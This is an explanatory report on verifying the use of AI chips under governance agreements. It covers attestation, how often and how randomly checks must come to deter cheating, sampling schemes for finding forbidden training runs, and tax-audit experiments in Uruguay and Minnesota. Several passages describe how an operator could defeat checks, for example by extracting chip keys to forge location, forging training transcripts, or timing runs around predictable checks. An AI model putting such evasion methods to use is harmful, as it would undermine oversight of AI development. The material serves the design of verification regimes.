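# How often and how randomly AI chips must be checked to deter cheating

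## How detection and penalty combine to deter cheating

AI chips are the processors on which developers train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company NVIDIA. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them, so people who want to enforce rules about AI often start with the chips. The United States already restricts which countries may buy the best ones, and some proposed international agreements would also limit what anyone may train on them.

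Rules like these need a way to tell whether people follow them. One candidate is attestation, a signed report from a chip, or from the system around it, about its identity, state, location or recent work. The operator is whoever runs the chips and might break the rules, and the verifier is whoever demands and checks the reports. Checks cost money and can expose trade secrets, so the verifier has to decide how many are enough and how unpredictable to make them. That depends on what the operator stands to gain or lose by cheating and how likely a check is to catch it.

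### What an attestation contains

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can already produce attestations, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these chips, describes how. NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root certificate, so a verifier can confirm that the GPU is genuine. The chip combines the fused key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. Each report holds 64 records, and each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data change) of a component, such as the firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

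An operator could try to save a clean report and submit it again later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip must include it in the report it signs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in an attestation result, has an entry for whether the nonce in the report matches the one the verifier sent. A valid report therefore describes the chip at about the time of the request.

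At present, the chip's own user usually requests the check. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, sends signed measurements to the company's verification servers and gets back a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Its attestation feature works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Before the service's release, NVIDIA described it as opt-in and installed by the customer. Intel (2026) also runs a verification service, which can check an NVIDIA GPU together with the protected virtual machine that uses it. Daily checks of a chip's state are therefore already an ordinary commercial product, but they are meant for owners who want to find faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) instead has the developer prove something about its workload to a regulator, and that developer may want the check to find nothing.

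A verifier might use attestation to check that a chip is unaltered, as just described, or to check where it is or what work it has done. The leading proposal for checking location is ping-based location verification, in which trusted servers at known places time the chip's signed replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, judged this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot remove it, so although a fast reply shows that the chip is near, a slow one does not show that it is far away.

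The work a chip has done is the hardest of these to attest. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss hardware-supported reports on the amount of computing used, the data and the training techniques, but mostly as future possibilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise says that workload attestation needs more research before a regulator could rely on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe chips that log traces of their activity, and devices outside the chip that tap network traffic or measure power use. According to the paper, nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

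### What a check can see, and for how long

A location ping is a snapshot check, which shows only where the chip is at that moment. A log of the chip's computations would allow a record check, which also shows what happened since the previous check. Violations can be lasting or temporary. If someone moves a chip abroad for good, the violation is lasting and will still be there at later checks. A forbidden training run is temporary, and a snapshot check finds nothing wrong once the run has ended and the chips have gone back to permitted work.

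The frequency of checks matters most when each check shows only what the chips are doing at that moment and the violation is temporary, because a check must then happen during the violation to catch it. Even rare checks will probably catch a lasting violation eventually, and checking more often mainly shortens the time during which the operator profits. Checking logs of past activity can reveal a temporary violation after it ends, until the log expires or the operator alters it.

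### When cheating stops paying

The standard way to think about the operator's choice comes from the economics of crime. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G. An operator that a check catches forfeits the gain and loses a further amount L, which might be a fine or the right to buy more chips. Let P be the detection probability, the chance that at least one check catches the violation over its whole length or by a stated deadline. Cheating then brings G with probability 1 − P and costs L with probability P. On average it pays as long as

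(1 − P) × G > P × L

and this rearranges to P < G/(G + L). Once the detection probability reaches G/(G + L), cheating no longer pays. The absolute size of the stakes drops out, and only the ratio of L to G matters.

The reasoning goes back to Becker (1974), who proposed in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. His punishment f is the full difference between getting away with the offence and being punished for it, so it equals G + L when the offender also forfeits the gain. For a risk-neutral offender, deterrence depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the punishment, so halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged. Risk-averse offenders respond more to a larger punishment, while risk-seeking offenders respond more to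 a higher probability of detection. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought probability had the greater effect, which in his framework would imply that offenders, on balance, prefer risk.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same idea to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide and, if caught, pays a penalty rate on the hidden part instead of the ordinary tax rate. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* restates the result that hiding some income pays whenever the tax rate exceeds the penalty rate multiplied by the probability of detection. This is the G/(G + L) rule, where G is the tax saved on each hidden dollar and L, the further loss, is the penalty minus that tax. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays when the probability of detection is below one half.

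In the tax model, this threshold does not depend on how much the taxpayer dislikes risk, because even a cautious taxpayer can hide just a little. A large training run is closer to all or nothing, so a cautious operator might abandon it at a detection probability somewhat below G/(G + L), while a risk-seeking one might be deterred only at a higher probability.

With a threshold of one half, the simple model predicts that nearly everyone would evade tax at realistic audit rates, which Sandmo puts well below 10%. He gives several reasons why this need not follow. Taxpayers may overestimate their chance of being audited, and some would feel guilty about evading. Employers also report wages directly, so hiding them is hopeless. He also warns that the model treats being discovered as the same as being convicted. The two could differ widely for chips, since a slow ping or a mismatched hash may have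 an innocent explanation. P should therefore be the chance that a cheater is both caught and penalized.

It is also a strong assumption that an operator who is caught forfeits G. Authorities can seize a smuggled chip, but an operator can copy a trained model and hide the copy. If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from G/(G + L) to G/L. The difference is small when L is four times G (25% instead of 20%), but when L is smaller than G, even certain detection fails to deter cheating.

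Large penalties can only partly replace frequent checks. Becker's model favors rare checks and very large penalties for offenders who are neutral or averse to risk, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs little. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and a powerful state is hard to fine. Larger penalties can also weaken the verifier's incentive to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in games where the verifier decides each time whether to inspect. A larger penalty leads it to inspect less, and in equilibrium the amount of cheating stays the same. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, though offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. The G/(G + L) rule therefore depends on the verifier committing to a schedule and keeping to it when cheating seems rare.

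### From a detection probability to a schedule

To turn a required probability into a frequency, suppose that checks arrive at random, at an average rate of r per day, and that knowing the time since the last check doesn't help the operator predict the next one. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a check comes now given that none has come since the last one, is then always r. Each check made during a violation reveals it with probability s, the check's sensitivity.

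Now cut a violation of length D into n short slices. In any one slice, a check that reveals the violation arrives with probability of about rsD/n. The operator escapes in all n slices with probability (1 − rsD/n)^n, and as the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−rsD). The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−rsD)

where rsD is simply the average number of revealing checks during the violation. Repeated audits in fixed rounds follow the same logic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. A given defect comes to light with probability 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three, well short of three times 0.32, because later audits partly duplicate earlier ones.

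Take a forbidden training run that lasts 60 days, and snapshot checks with a sensitivity of 0.5, perhaps because each one covers only a sample of the operator's chips. Then rsD is 30r, and the required frequency depends heavily on the penalty:

| Further loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed | Average gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the gain | 9% | 315 days |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 134 days |
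| Equal to the gain | 50% | 43 days |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 19 days |

An average gap of 134 days between checks is enough to deter cheating because the one operator in five who gets caught loses four times what each of the others gains. This holds even though the average gap is more than twice the length of the run and nearly two runs in three would go unchecked. It also depends completely on the checks being random. If the verifier checked exactly every 134 days, the operator could start the morning after one check and finish more than two months before the next.

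Rate and sensitivity enter the formula only as a product, so doubling a check's sensitivity has the same effect as checking twice as often. Duration matters just as much, and the operator has some control over it. Finishing the run in 30 days on twice as many chips would cut detection from 80% to about 55% at the 19-day frequency, unless the extra chips also made each check more likely to hit one. Splitting the run into six ten-day pieces would not help the operator, since the total exposure would still be 60 days. If a reliable log kept evidence for 90 days after the run ended, the exposure would grow from 60 days to 150, and checks about every 47 days would be as effective as snapshots every 19 days.

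Deterring a violation also requires a lower chance of detection than reliably catching one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers, where findings of a secret breach arrive at random, as in the formula above. Gan's illustrative payoffs to a country are 2.5 for keeping to the pause, 3.2 for an undetected breakout, and 1.0 for a detected one. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected, so deterring it takes a detection chance of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the other side has twelve months to respond, one finding every 31 months on average is enough. But a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take a finding about every four months on average.

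The verifier of the 60-day run faces the same choice. It may want to aim for 95% detection regardless of the penalty if even one completed run would be a disaster, or if some operators will attempt one however likely they are to be caught. That takes a check about every 10 days.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These frequencies are based on the assumption that the operator knows the probability of detection and weighs it rationally. But as Sandmo stresses for taxpayers, the decision depends on the probability the operator believes, and an operator that has never been checked may believe almost anything. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, found that firms reacted to the threat of an audit but neglected its probability, so they doubt that even established businesses weigh the odds rationally.

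A third assumption is that the operator cannot predict when checks will happen. Advance notice, a visible pattern or a leak would let it pause the run, pass the check and then resume. The effective sensitivity of the checks could then fall close to zero, even if the official schedule stayed the same.

The last assumption, that checks fail independently, is the one least likely to hold for hardware. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the formula gives each check a separate 50% chance of catching a cheater, so enough checks will catch anyone. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that remote location checks depend on the chip's private key staying secret, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract it. An operator that has the key can forge the chip's location at every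 check. If the 0.5 meant that half of all operators could fool every check and the other half could fool none, average detection would never rise above 50%, however frequent the checks, and the operators with extracted keys would face no risk of detection.

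## Sampling chips to find a forbidden training run

An operator with 100,000 chips could run a forbidden training job on a few hundred of them and keep the rest on permitted work. The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because clear evidence from one chip used for the forbidden job is enough. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, gave the first detailed scheme for inspecting only a random sample. The scheme starts from a register of every chip and its owner, which governments could build because only a few factories make such chips. Without a register, an operator could train on chips that the verifier doesn't know about and so can't sample.

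### What each chip records

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware pauses the chip at random moments, copies those weights to the operator's storage and computes a hash of the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights first. Shavit's examples assume one copy per chip every ten days on average. Copying more often would slow training more, since one paused chip can hold up all the others in the run.

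A hash alone doesn't reveal how a model was trained. The operator must keep a transcript of each training run, with its settings, its data in order and full copies of the weights at intervals, and match every hash to a transcript. To test the match, the verifier picks a few stretches of the run, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the result is close to the operator's. The results will differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because of small hardware effects. The two sides would do this on a cluster they both trust, so that the verifier never sees the data or the model.

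The main danger is a forged transcript. Other researchers had already fooled earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit leaves a secure one as an open problem. Making the operator commit to its data and settings before training starts would help, because it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. But that is hard for methods that generate their data as they run, such as some kinds of reinforcement learning, which is now a standard stage of training.

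An inspector then examines each sampled chip in the data centre or at a neutral site, confirming its serial number, reading the logged hashes and looking for tampering. Shavit doesn't rely on remote attestation alone because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip may be able to defeat its protections, though usually not without leaving damage. Physical inspection therefore gives the verifier some chance of catching an operator that can fool every remote check.

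### How many chips to draw

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips took part in the forbidden run and that each of them holds evidence of it. One random draw misses them all with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

and solving for n gives n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − f). If 1% of the chips are cheating and the verifier wants a 95% chance of catching at least one, this comes to 298.07, so it must draw 299 chips. If only 0.1% are cheating, it must draw 2,995. For small fractions, 3/f is a good approximation.

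The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing 299 chips works as well for a stock of 10 million as for one of 10,000, as long as 1% are being used to cheat. In practice, a run of a given size takes up a smaller fraction of a larger stock, so larger operators need more draws. The same formula gives the sensitivity of a single inspection visit. If 1% of chips are being used to cheat, a visit that covers 69 random chips has a sensitivity of 0.5.

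The verifier can spread the draws out over time. If the run lasts a year, drawing 25 chips a month is enough, because each draw has the same 1% chance of picking a chip used in the run, no matter when the draw takes place. The verifier should keep chips it has already inspected in the pool, or the operator could safely move the run onto them.

Lasting logs matter most when the run is short. Suppose the verifier draws 299 chips a year and the forbidden run takes 1% of the chips for 60 days. Only about 49 draws fall within those 60 days, so if each draw shows only what the chip is doing at that moment, the verifier catches the run 39% of the time. If the logs last for a year after the run ends, about 348 draws could find it, and detection rises to 97%. Much of that extra detection comes after the operator has its model, so it helps to deter a run but does little to stop one in progress.

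### The figures from 2023

Shavit's formula also includes a way to calculate f. If a run takes H operations and lasts D days, and each chip can do a operations per day, the run occupies at least H/(aD) chips. For an operator with C chips, f is therefore H/(aDC).

The other addition is that a guilty chip may not have logged anything yet. If it logs at random moments, λ times a day on average, then after M days it holds at least one entry with probability 1 − exp(−λM), by the same reasoning as for checks that arrive at random. With one entry every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days, that is 95%. The number of draws over the whole run is then

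n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f × (1 − exp(−λM)))

and the verifier makes a share M/D of them in each monitoring period.

Shavit applied this to NVIDIA's H100, then a leading chip, assuming that a training run lasts a year and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting it. A run of about 10^25 operations would occupy 314 chips. If the operator had 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to inspect 771 a year, or about 63 a month. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy ten chips, and finding it would take 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit also considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a 10^25 run among them would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

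These numbers apply only to runs of at least 2H operations, where H is the legal limit, because the first H operations of any run are legal and log entries from them don't prove a violation. On the other hand, Shavit assumes that the operator gets the full rated speed out of every chip. If the operator gets only 40% of that speed, the run needs two and a half times as many chips, and the verifier needs only about 40% as many draws.

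Using fewer chips for longer does little to help the operator avoid detection. If the verifier makes v draws a day, the expected number of hits during the run is v × D × H/(aDC), and the D cancels. Halving the chips and doubling the duration halves the chance of a hit per draw but doubles the number of draws. Shavit found that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Finishing faster with more chips doesn't help either when logs persist, because the run leaves traces on more chips. A run that needs fewer operations in total is harder to detect.

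### Smaller runs need more inspections

Training compute is much lower than many outsiders had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest ones, and that the important question is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take.

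Shavit's assumptions give the following numbers of inspections for a 90% chance of detection, with H100s and a run that lasts a year:

| Operations past the limit | Chips in the run | Draws a year from 100,000 chips | Draws a year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 76 | 7,600 |
| 10^25 | 317 | 760 | 76,000 |
| 10^24 | 32 | 7,600 | 760,000 |

Finding a training run one-tenth the size takes ten times as many inspections. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators set their threshold for large developers' models at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At an operator with 100,000 chips, that change would increase the inspections a sampling scheme needs from a handful a month to more than 60.

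Deterrence again takes much less sampling than near-certain detection. When L is four times G, the required 20% chance of detection takes only 74 draws a year for the 10^25 run among 100,000 chips.

The stock of chips is also growing. The number of draws needed for a run of fixed size is proportional to aC, the operator's total computing capacity, so it rises with faster chips as well as with more chips. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI scaling* by the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, the number of draws needed at the largest site would more than triple each year. The verifier also can't save work by drawing only from the best-known developers, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

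### Operators that want to stay hidden

Sampling leaves most chips unexamined in any given year, even when the operator is a rival state with excellent hackers. The usual justification is an idea from cryptography. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* describes an adversary that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its whole design on this assumption. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one loses the first time it is detected. The verifier can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, by raising the detection probability above G/(G + L).

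The assumption seems reasonable for a company, or for a state that wants the agreement to last. It is less reasonable for a state that plans to leave the agreement soon or expects the finished model to protect it from punishment. Random sampling can at best give warning of cheating by such a state.

Cankaya's design samples records instead of chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic going in and out of a group of AI servers and hash it. The verifier receives the hashes immediately, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them. Changing a single bit of the data would change its hash, and the operator had to commit to its records before anyone knew which ones the verifier would pick. Computers that each side has chosen for itself then repeat the recorded computation inside a sealed facility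 and release little more than a verdict. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so tests that don't exist yet could still catch a cheater.

By the same sampling formula, if 3,000 random records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the records are false, however many there are. In the web version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests that checking becomes statistically useful at hundreds to thousands of records per audit period. One cryptographic method could check records without a sealed facility. It takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so 28 chips could produce about 3,000 proofs a day.

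A small percentage of a large data centre's computing is still a lot, though. If records are proportional to computing, 0.1% of the records from a year's work by 100,000 H100s would cover about 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times what GPT-3 took to train.

A commenter on Cankaya's post objected that the two sides would need at least a chip-tracking system they both trust, because a government and its companies could otherwise build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed but treated this as a separate and mostly political problem. Shavit's register of chips is meant to close the same gap.

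### When a mismatch is innocent

The sampling formula assumes that a hit proves cheating, but Cankaya points out that it often won't. A hash could also fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The threat of detection deters much less if operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

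Suppose that one honest chip in a thousand produces a mismatch. With the 760 draws a year from the table, an honest operator has roughly a 53% chance of at least one mismatch during the year, compared with about 95% for a cheater. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 5%, finding a mismatch should raise it to only about 9%. A mismatch is therefore mainly a reason to examine that chip more closely.

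Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem because it involves many more checks. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU and trained a monitor on permitted work only. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training interspersed with permitted work, typically within three seconds, but also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if every chip behaved the same way, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. The monitor can also fail without the verifier noticing if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like.

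Cankaya's design sorts failures by how much they prove. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, or the data don't match it, the operator has failed the check outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied or something may have broken, so an investigation follows. Disagreement among the checking computers also triggers an investigation. Cankaya says only that the two sides must agree on the investigation's procedure in advance and that it must attribute the mismatch to either error or malice.

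In another reply to the post, a commenter argued that innocent mismatches would be common. Exact repetition requires all the software, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, to behave identically, and any update can break this without anyone noticing. Preventing such breaks would burden honest and dishonest operators alike. Cankaya thinks the burden is manageable if the operator records a few details, such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together, and has demonstrated exact repetition on a small language model. The commenter accepted that this works for running one model, but doubted that anyone could maintain it for every training run across a fleet.

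Solving the problem by tolerating a few unexplained mismatches would make a forbidden run much harder to detect. If the agreement allowed three a year, the 760 draws that otherwise catch a 10^25 run 90% of the time would put the operator over the limit only about 20% of the time, leaving aside any honest faults. Examining each mismatch more closely lowers the chance of detection much less than ignoring some of them.

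### Accounting for every chip-hour

Two surveys of compute verification treat random sampling as one tool among many. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An employee could still reveal a training run that sampling misses. Baker and colleagues' survey covers projects that use thousands of chips for multiple months, but as training takes less compute, some runs are starting to fall below that scale. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 1,300 H100s for three months, or fewer of any newer chip.

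*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier re-runs part of the declared work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheater could split one large run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the verifier may also have to monitor fairly small data centres.

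Neither survey's summary specifies how much of the declared work the verifier should re-run, or how often. The size of the forbidden run suggests how precise the checks must be. A run of 10^25 operations is about 0.3% of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chips' time to rule out such a run.

Current proposals are much less precise than that. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log all their workloads and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be good enough for their purpose of checking that a company has moved most of its computing away from making models more capable. But 6% of a year's work by 100,000 H100s is nearly 2 × 10^26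 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train.

Under their proposal, each report would describe about 30 projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a company disguised a forbidden run as one of these projects, and it used 1% of the computing in that category, each report would have a 26% chance of including it. Over a 60-day run, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of four reports included it. The auditor would still have to notice that the description was false.

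Some researchers would rather avoid having to tell permitted training from forbidden training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in rules that would let the monitored chips run only approved models and ban all training on them. The verifier would recompute a random sample of the outputs to confirm that they came from those models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run would keep losing its progress even if nobody detected it. Its author knew of no prototype that combined this with sufficiently strict checks on the outputs.

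## Uruguay's audit letters and how firms respond to the odds

The formulas so far assume that operators know the odds of detection and act on them. Economists tested this assumption in 2015, when Uruguay's tax authority sent letters about audits to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms and varied the audit odds mentioned in them. In the final version of the study, published in 2023, Bérgolo and colleagues concluded that mentioning audits made firms pay more tax but that the odds made no difference. However, their estimates don't rule out an effect of the odds as firmly as this conclusion suggests.

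The experiment concerned value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax of 22% on most goods. Invoices were on paper, and officials could check them only in an audit, so audits were almost the only risk for a firm that evaded VAT. Firms evaded about 26% of the VAT they owed, according to an earlier estimate.

### Honest letters with different odds

Legal constraints kept the tax authority from simply quoting different odds to similar firms. Bérgolo and colleagues got around this by drawing a small sample for each firm, made up of 50 others of similar size from the authority's records. They calculated how many of the 50 had been audited and what penalties evaders had paid, and put the results in the letter. Because the samples differed, similar firms received different numbers, all of them honest estimates. The stated chance of an audit within three years ranged from 2% to 25% and averaged 11.7%. The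 stated penalty, on top of the unpaid tax, ranged from 15% to 68% and averaged 30.6%.

Other firms got the same official letter with a different message. Some letters said that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit, and others described the schools and police cars that extra revenue could buy. A comparison group got the letter with no added message, which lets researchers separate the effect of each message from the effect of hearing from the tax authority.

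In a separate test of 4,048 firms that the authority considered high-risk, it told half that their chance of an audit in the next year was 25% and the other half that it was 50%. The authority committed to auditing them at those rates.

### What firms believed

Nobody surveyed the firms before the letters went out, so the best guide to their earlier beliefs is the group whose letters didn't mention odds. Nine months later, 137 of these firms put their chance of an audit within three years at 40.7% on average, about three and a half times the true figure. The average among 365 firms that had received the odds was 35.2%, so telling firms the odds seems to have made audits look slightly less likely. Beliefs about the penalty were almost exactly right, at 30.5%.

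Some of these answers were probably guesses. About 42% of the 137 firms answered exactly 50%, as people often do when they are unsure, but the other firms' answers still averaged 34.1%. Recently audited firms put the chance of another audit at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the rest.

### What firms paid

| Message added to the letter | Firms | Change in VAT paid, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
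| Odds of an audit and size of penalty | 10,272 | +7.0% | +3.2% |
| Evading doubles the odds | 2,039 | +7.1% | +3.2% |
| What the revenue could buy | 2,017 | +5.1% | +0.4% |

These changes are relative to the 2,064 firms whose letter had no added message. All three first-year effects are statistically significant, and none of the second-year effects are.

The 7.0% increase in tax paid cut evasion by about a fifth. Firms were already paying about 74% of what they owed, so a 7.0% increase in their payments recovered about 5 of the 26 missing percentage points. Bérgolo and colleagues equate the increase with a 27% cut, because 7 is 27% of 26, but that treats the 7.0% as a share of the tax owed.

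The audit odds stated in the letter had no visible effect on VAT payments, which changed by −0.06% for each extra percentage point (95% confidence interval: −0.54% to +0.41%). The size of the penalty had no visible effect either.

The result for the high-risk firms is less clear. Those with a 50% chance of an audit paid about 5.6% more VAT than those with a 25% chance, which could be due to luck (p = 0.13). For all taxes together, the gap was about 6% and statistically significant. Bérgolo and colleagues count this test as further evidence that firms neglect probability, but 6% is close to the main sample's whole response to a message about audits. However, the 50% group's total tax payments had fallen by about 6% relative to the 25% group's in the year before the letters, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery.

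### Computing a deterrence elasticity

Deterrence elasticity is the percentage change in cheating for a one percent change in the chance of being checked. If it is −0.5, making checks 10% more likely reduces cheating by about 5%. Bérgolo and colleagues instead report the change in tax paid for each percentage-point change in the chance of an audit, so their figures need converting to elasticities.

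At the average audit odds of 11.7%, a one percent increase is 0.117 percentage points, which changes tax payments by 0.117 × −0.063%, or about −0.007%. Firms paid roughly 74 pesos for every 26 they evaded, so a 1% fall in payments means a 2.8% rise in evasion. The deterrence elasticity is therefore about +0.02 (confidence interval −0.14 to +0.18), which is effectively zero. Bérgolo and colleagues' preferred version of the Allingham–Sandmo model predicts that each added percentage point of audit odds would raise these firms' payments by 4.5%, which implies an elasticity of about −1.5.

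If high-risk firms with a 25% chance of an audit paid 74% of the VAT they owed, those with a 50% chance paid about 78%. Doubling the odds would then have reduced evasion from 26% to 22%, a factor of about 0.84. Since 0.84 is about 2^−0.25, the elasticity is roughly −0.25. It would be closer to zero if these firms evaded more than the average firm, as the authority suspected.

### Fear and other explanations

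Bérgolo and colleagues think that the thought of an audit works like a scarecrow, frightening owners into paying without weighing the probabilities. This would explain why payments rose even though the letters made audits seem less likely. However, the evidence for fear comes from other research, including laboratory studies and a survey in which 61% of American taxpayers said that fear of an audit influenced them. The letter about public spending also fits this explanation poorly. It raised first-year payments by 5.1% without adding anything about audits, and the gap between that and 7.0% is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

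The firms' overestimates can't explain the rise in payments. A calculating owner who expected a 41% chance of an audit and then learned that it was 12% should have evaded more. Some owners may have taken the letter as a sign that the authority had noticed them, although the authority told them it had picked them at random. Firms may also have expected fewer audits because they had started paying more.

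Inattention is a more plausible explanation. Owners may have forgotten about audits until the letter reminded them. Bérgolo and colleagues reject this because the effect lasted for months and because a reminder of high odds should have worked better than a reminder of low ones. But the second objection holds only if owners took in the number, and the survey is too small to show whether they did. Each extra percentage point in the letter raised owners' estimate of the odds by about 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.29.

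This also weakens the statistical test, because a firm's decision should depend on the audit odds it believes it faces. If beliefs moved by only 0.4 points for each point in the letter, and firms put their odds at around 35%, the data are compatible with an elasticity as strong as about −1 with respect to believed odds. Even if beliefs moved by only 0.1 points for each point in the letter, the experiment rules out the very strong response that the model predicts, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

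The stated odds were also all too low to make evasion unprofitable. With a further loss of 30.6% of the unpaid tax, the G/(G + L) rule puts the necessary detection probability at 77%, but the highest odds in any letter were 50%. Whichever letter it got, a risk-neutral firm would have expected to profit from evasion. It would have ignored the letters completely, so this calculation doesn't explain the 7% increase. The experiment therefore never tested what firms do when the odds are high enough to make evasion unprofitable.

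### Minnesota's certain examinations

In a Minnesota experiment, the letter put the chance of a check at 100%. In January 1995, the state's revenue department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and that it might review earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group twice as large got no letter. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) reported that letter recipients with incomes up to $100,000 paid an average of $87 more state tax than the control group, an increase of about 6%. The sample overrepresented people with low incomes or business income, and adjusting for this reduces the effect to $41.

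The threat raised payments most among people with more opportunity to evade. Those who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax, which suggests that no employer had withheld tax on some of their income, paid $186 more, or almost 10%, while the rest paid $36 more.

Taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Their incomes varied so much that the average effect on tax, a fall of $288, had a standard error of nearly $2,500. A test less sensitive to extreme values found a modest negative effect, and Coleman concluded that some had responded positively and others negatively. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, describe a sharp fall in the income that this group reported, and suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to start with a low figure.

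### Danish income that others report

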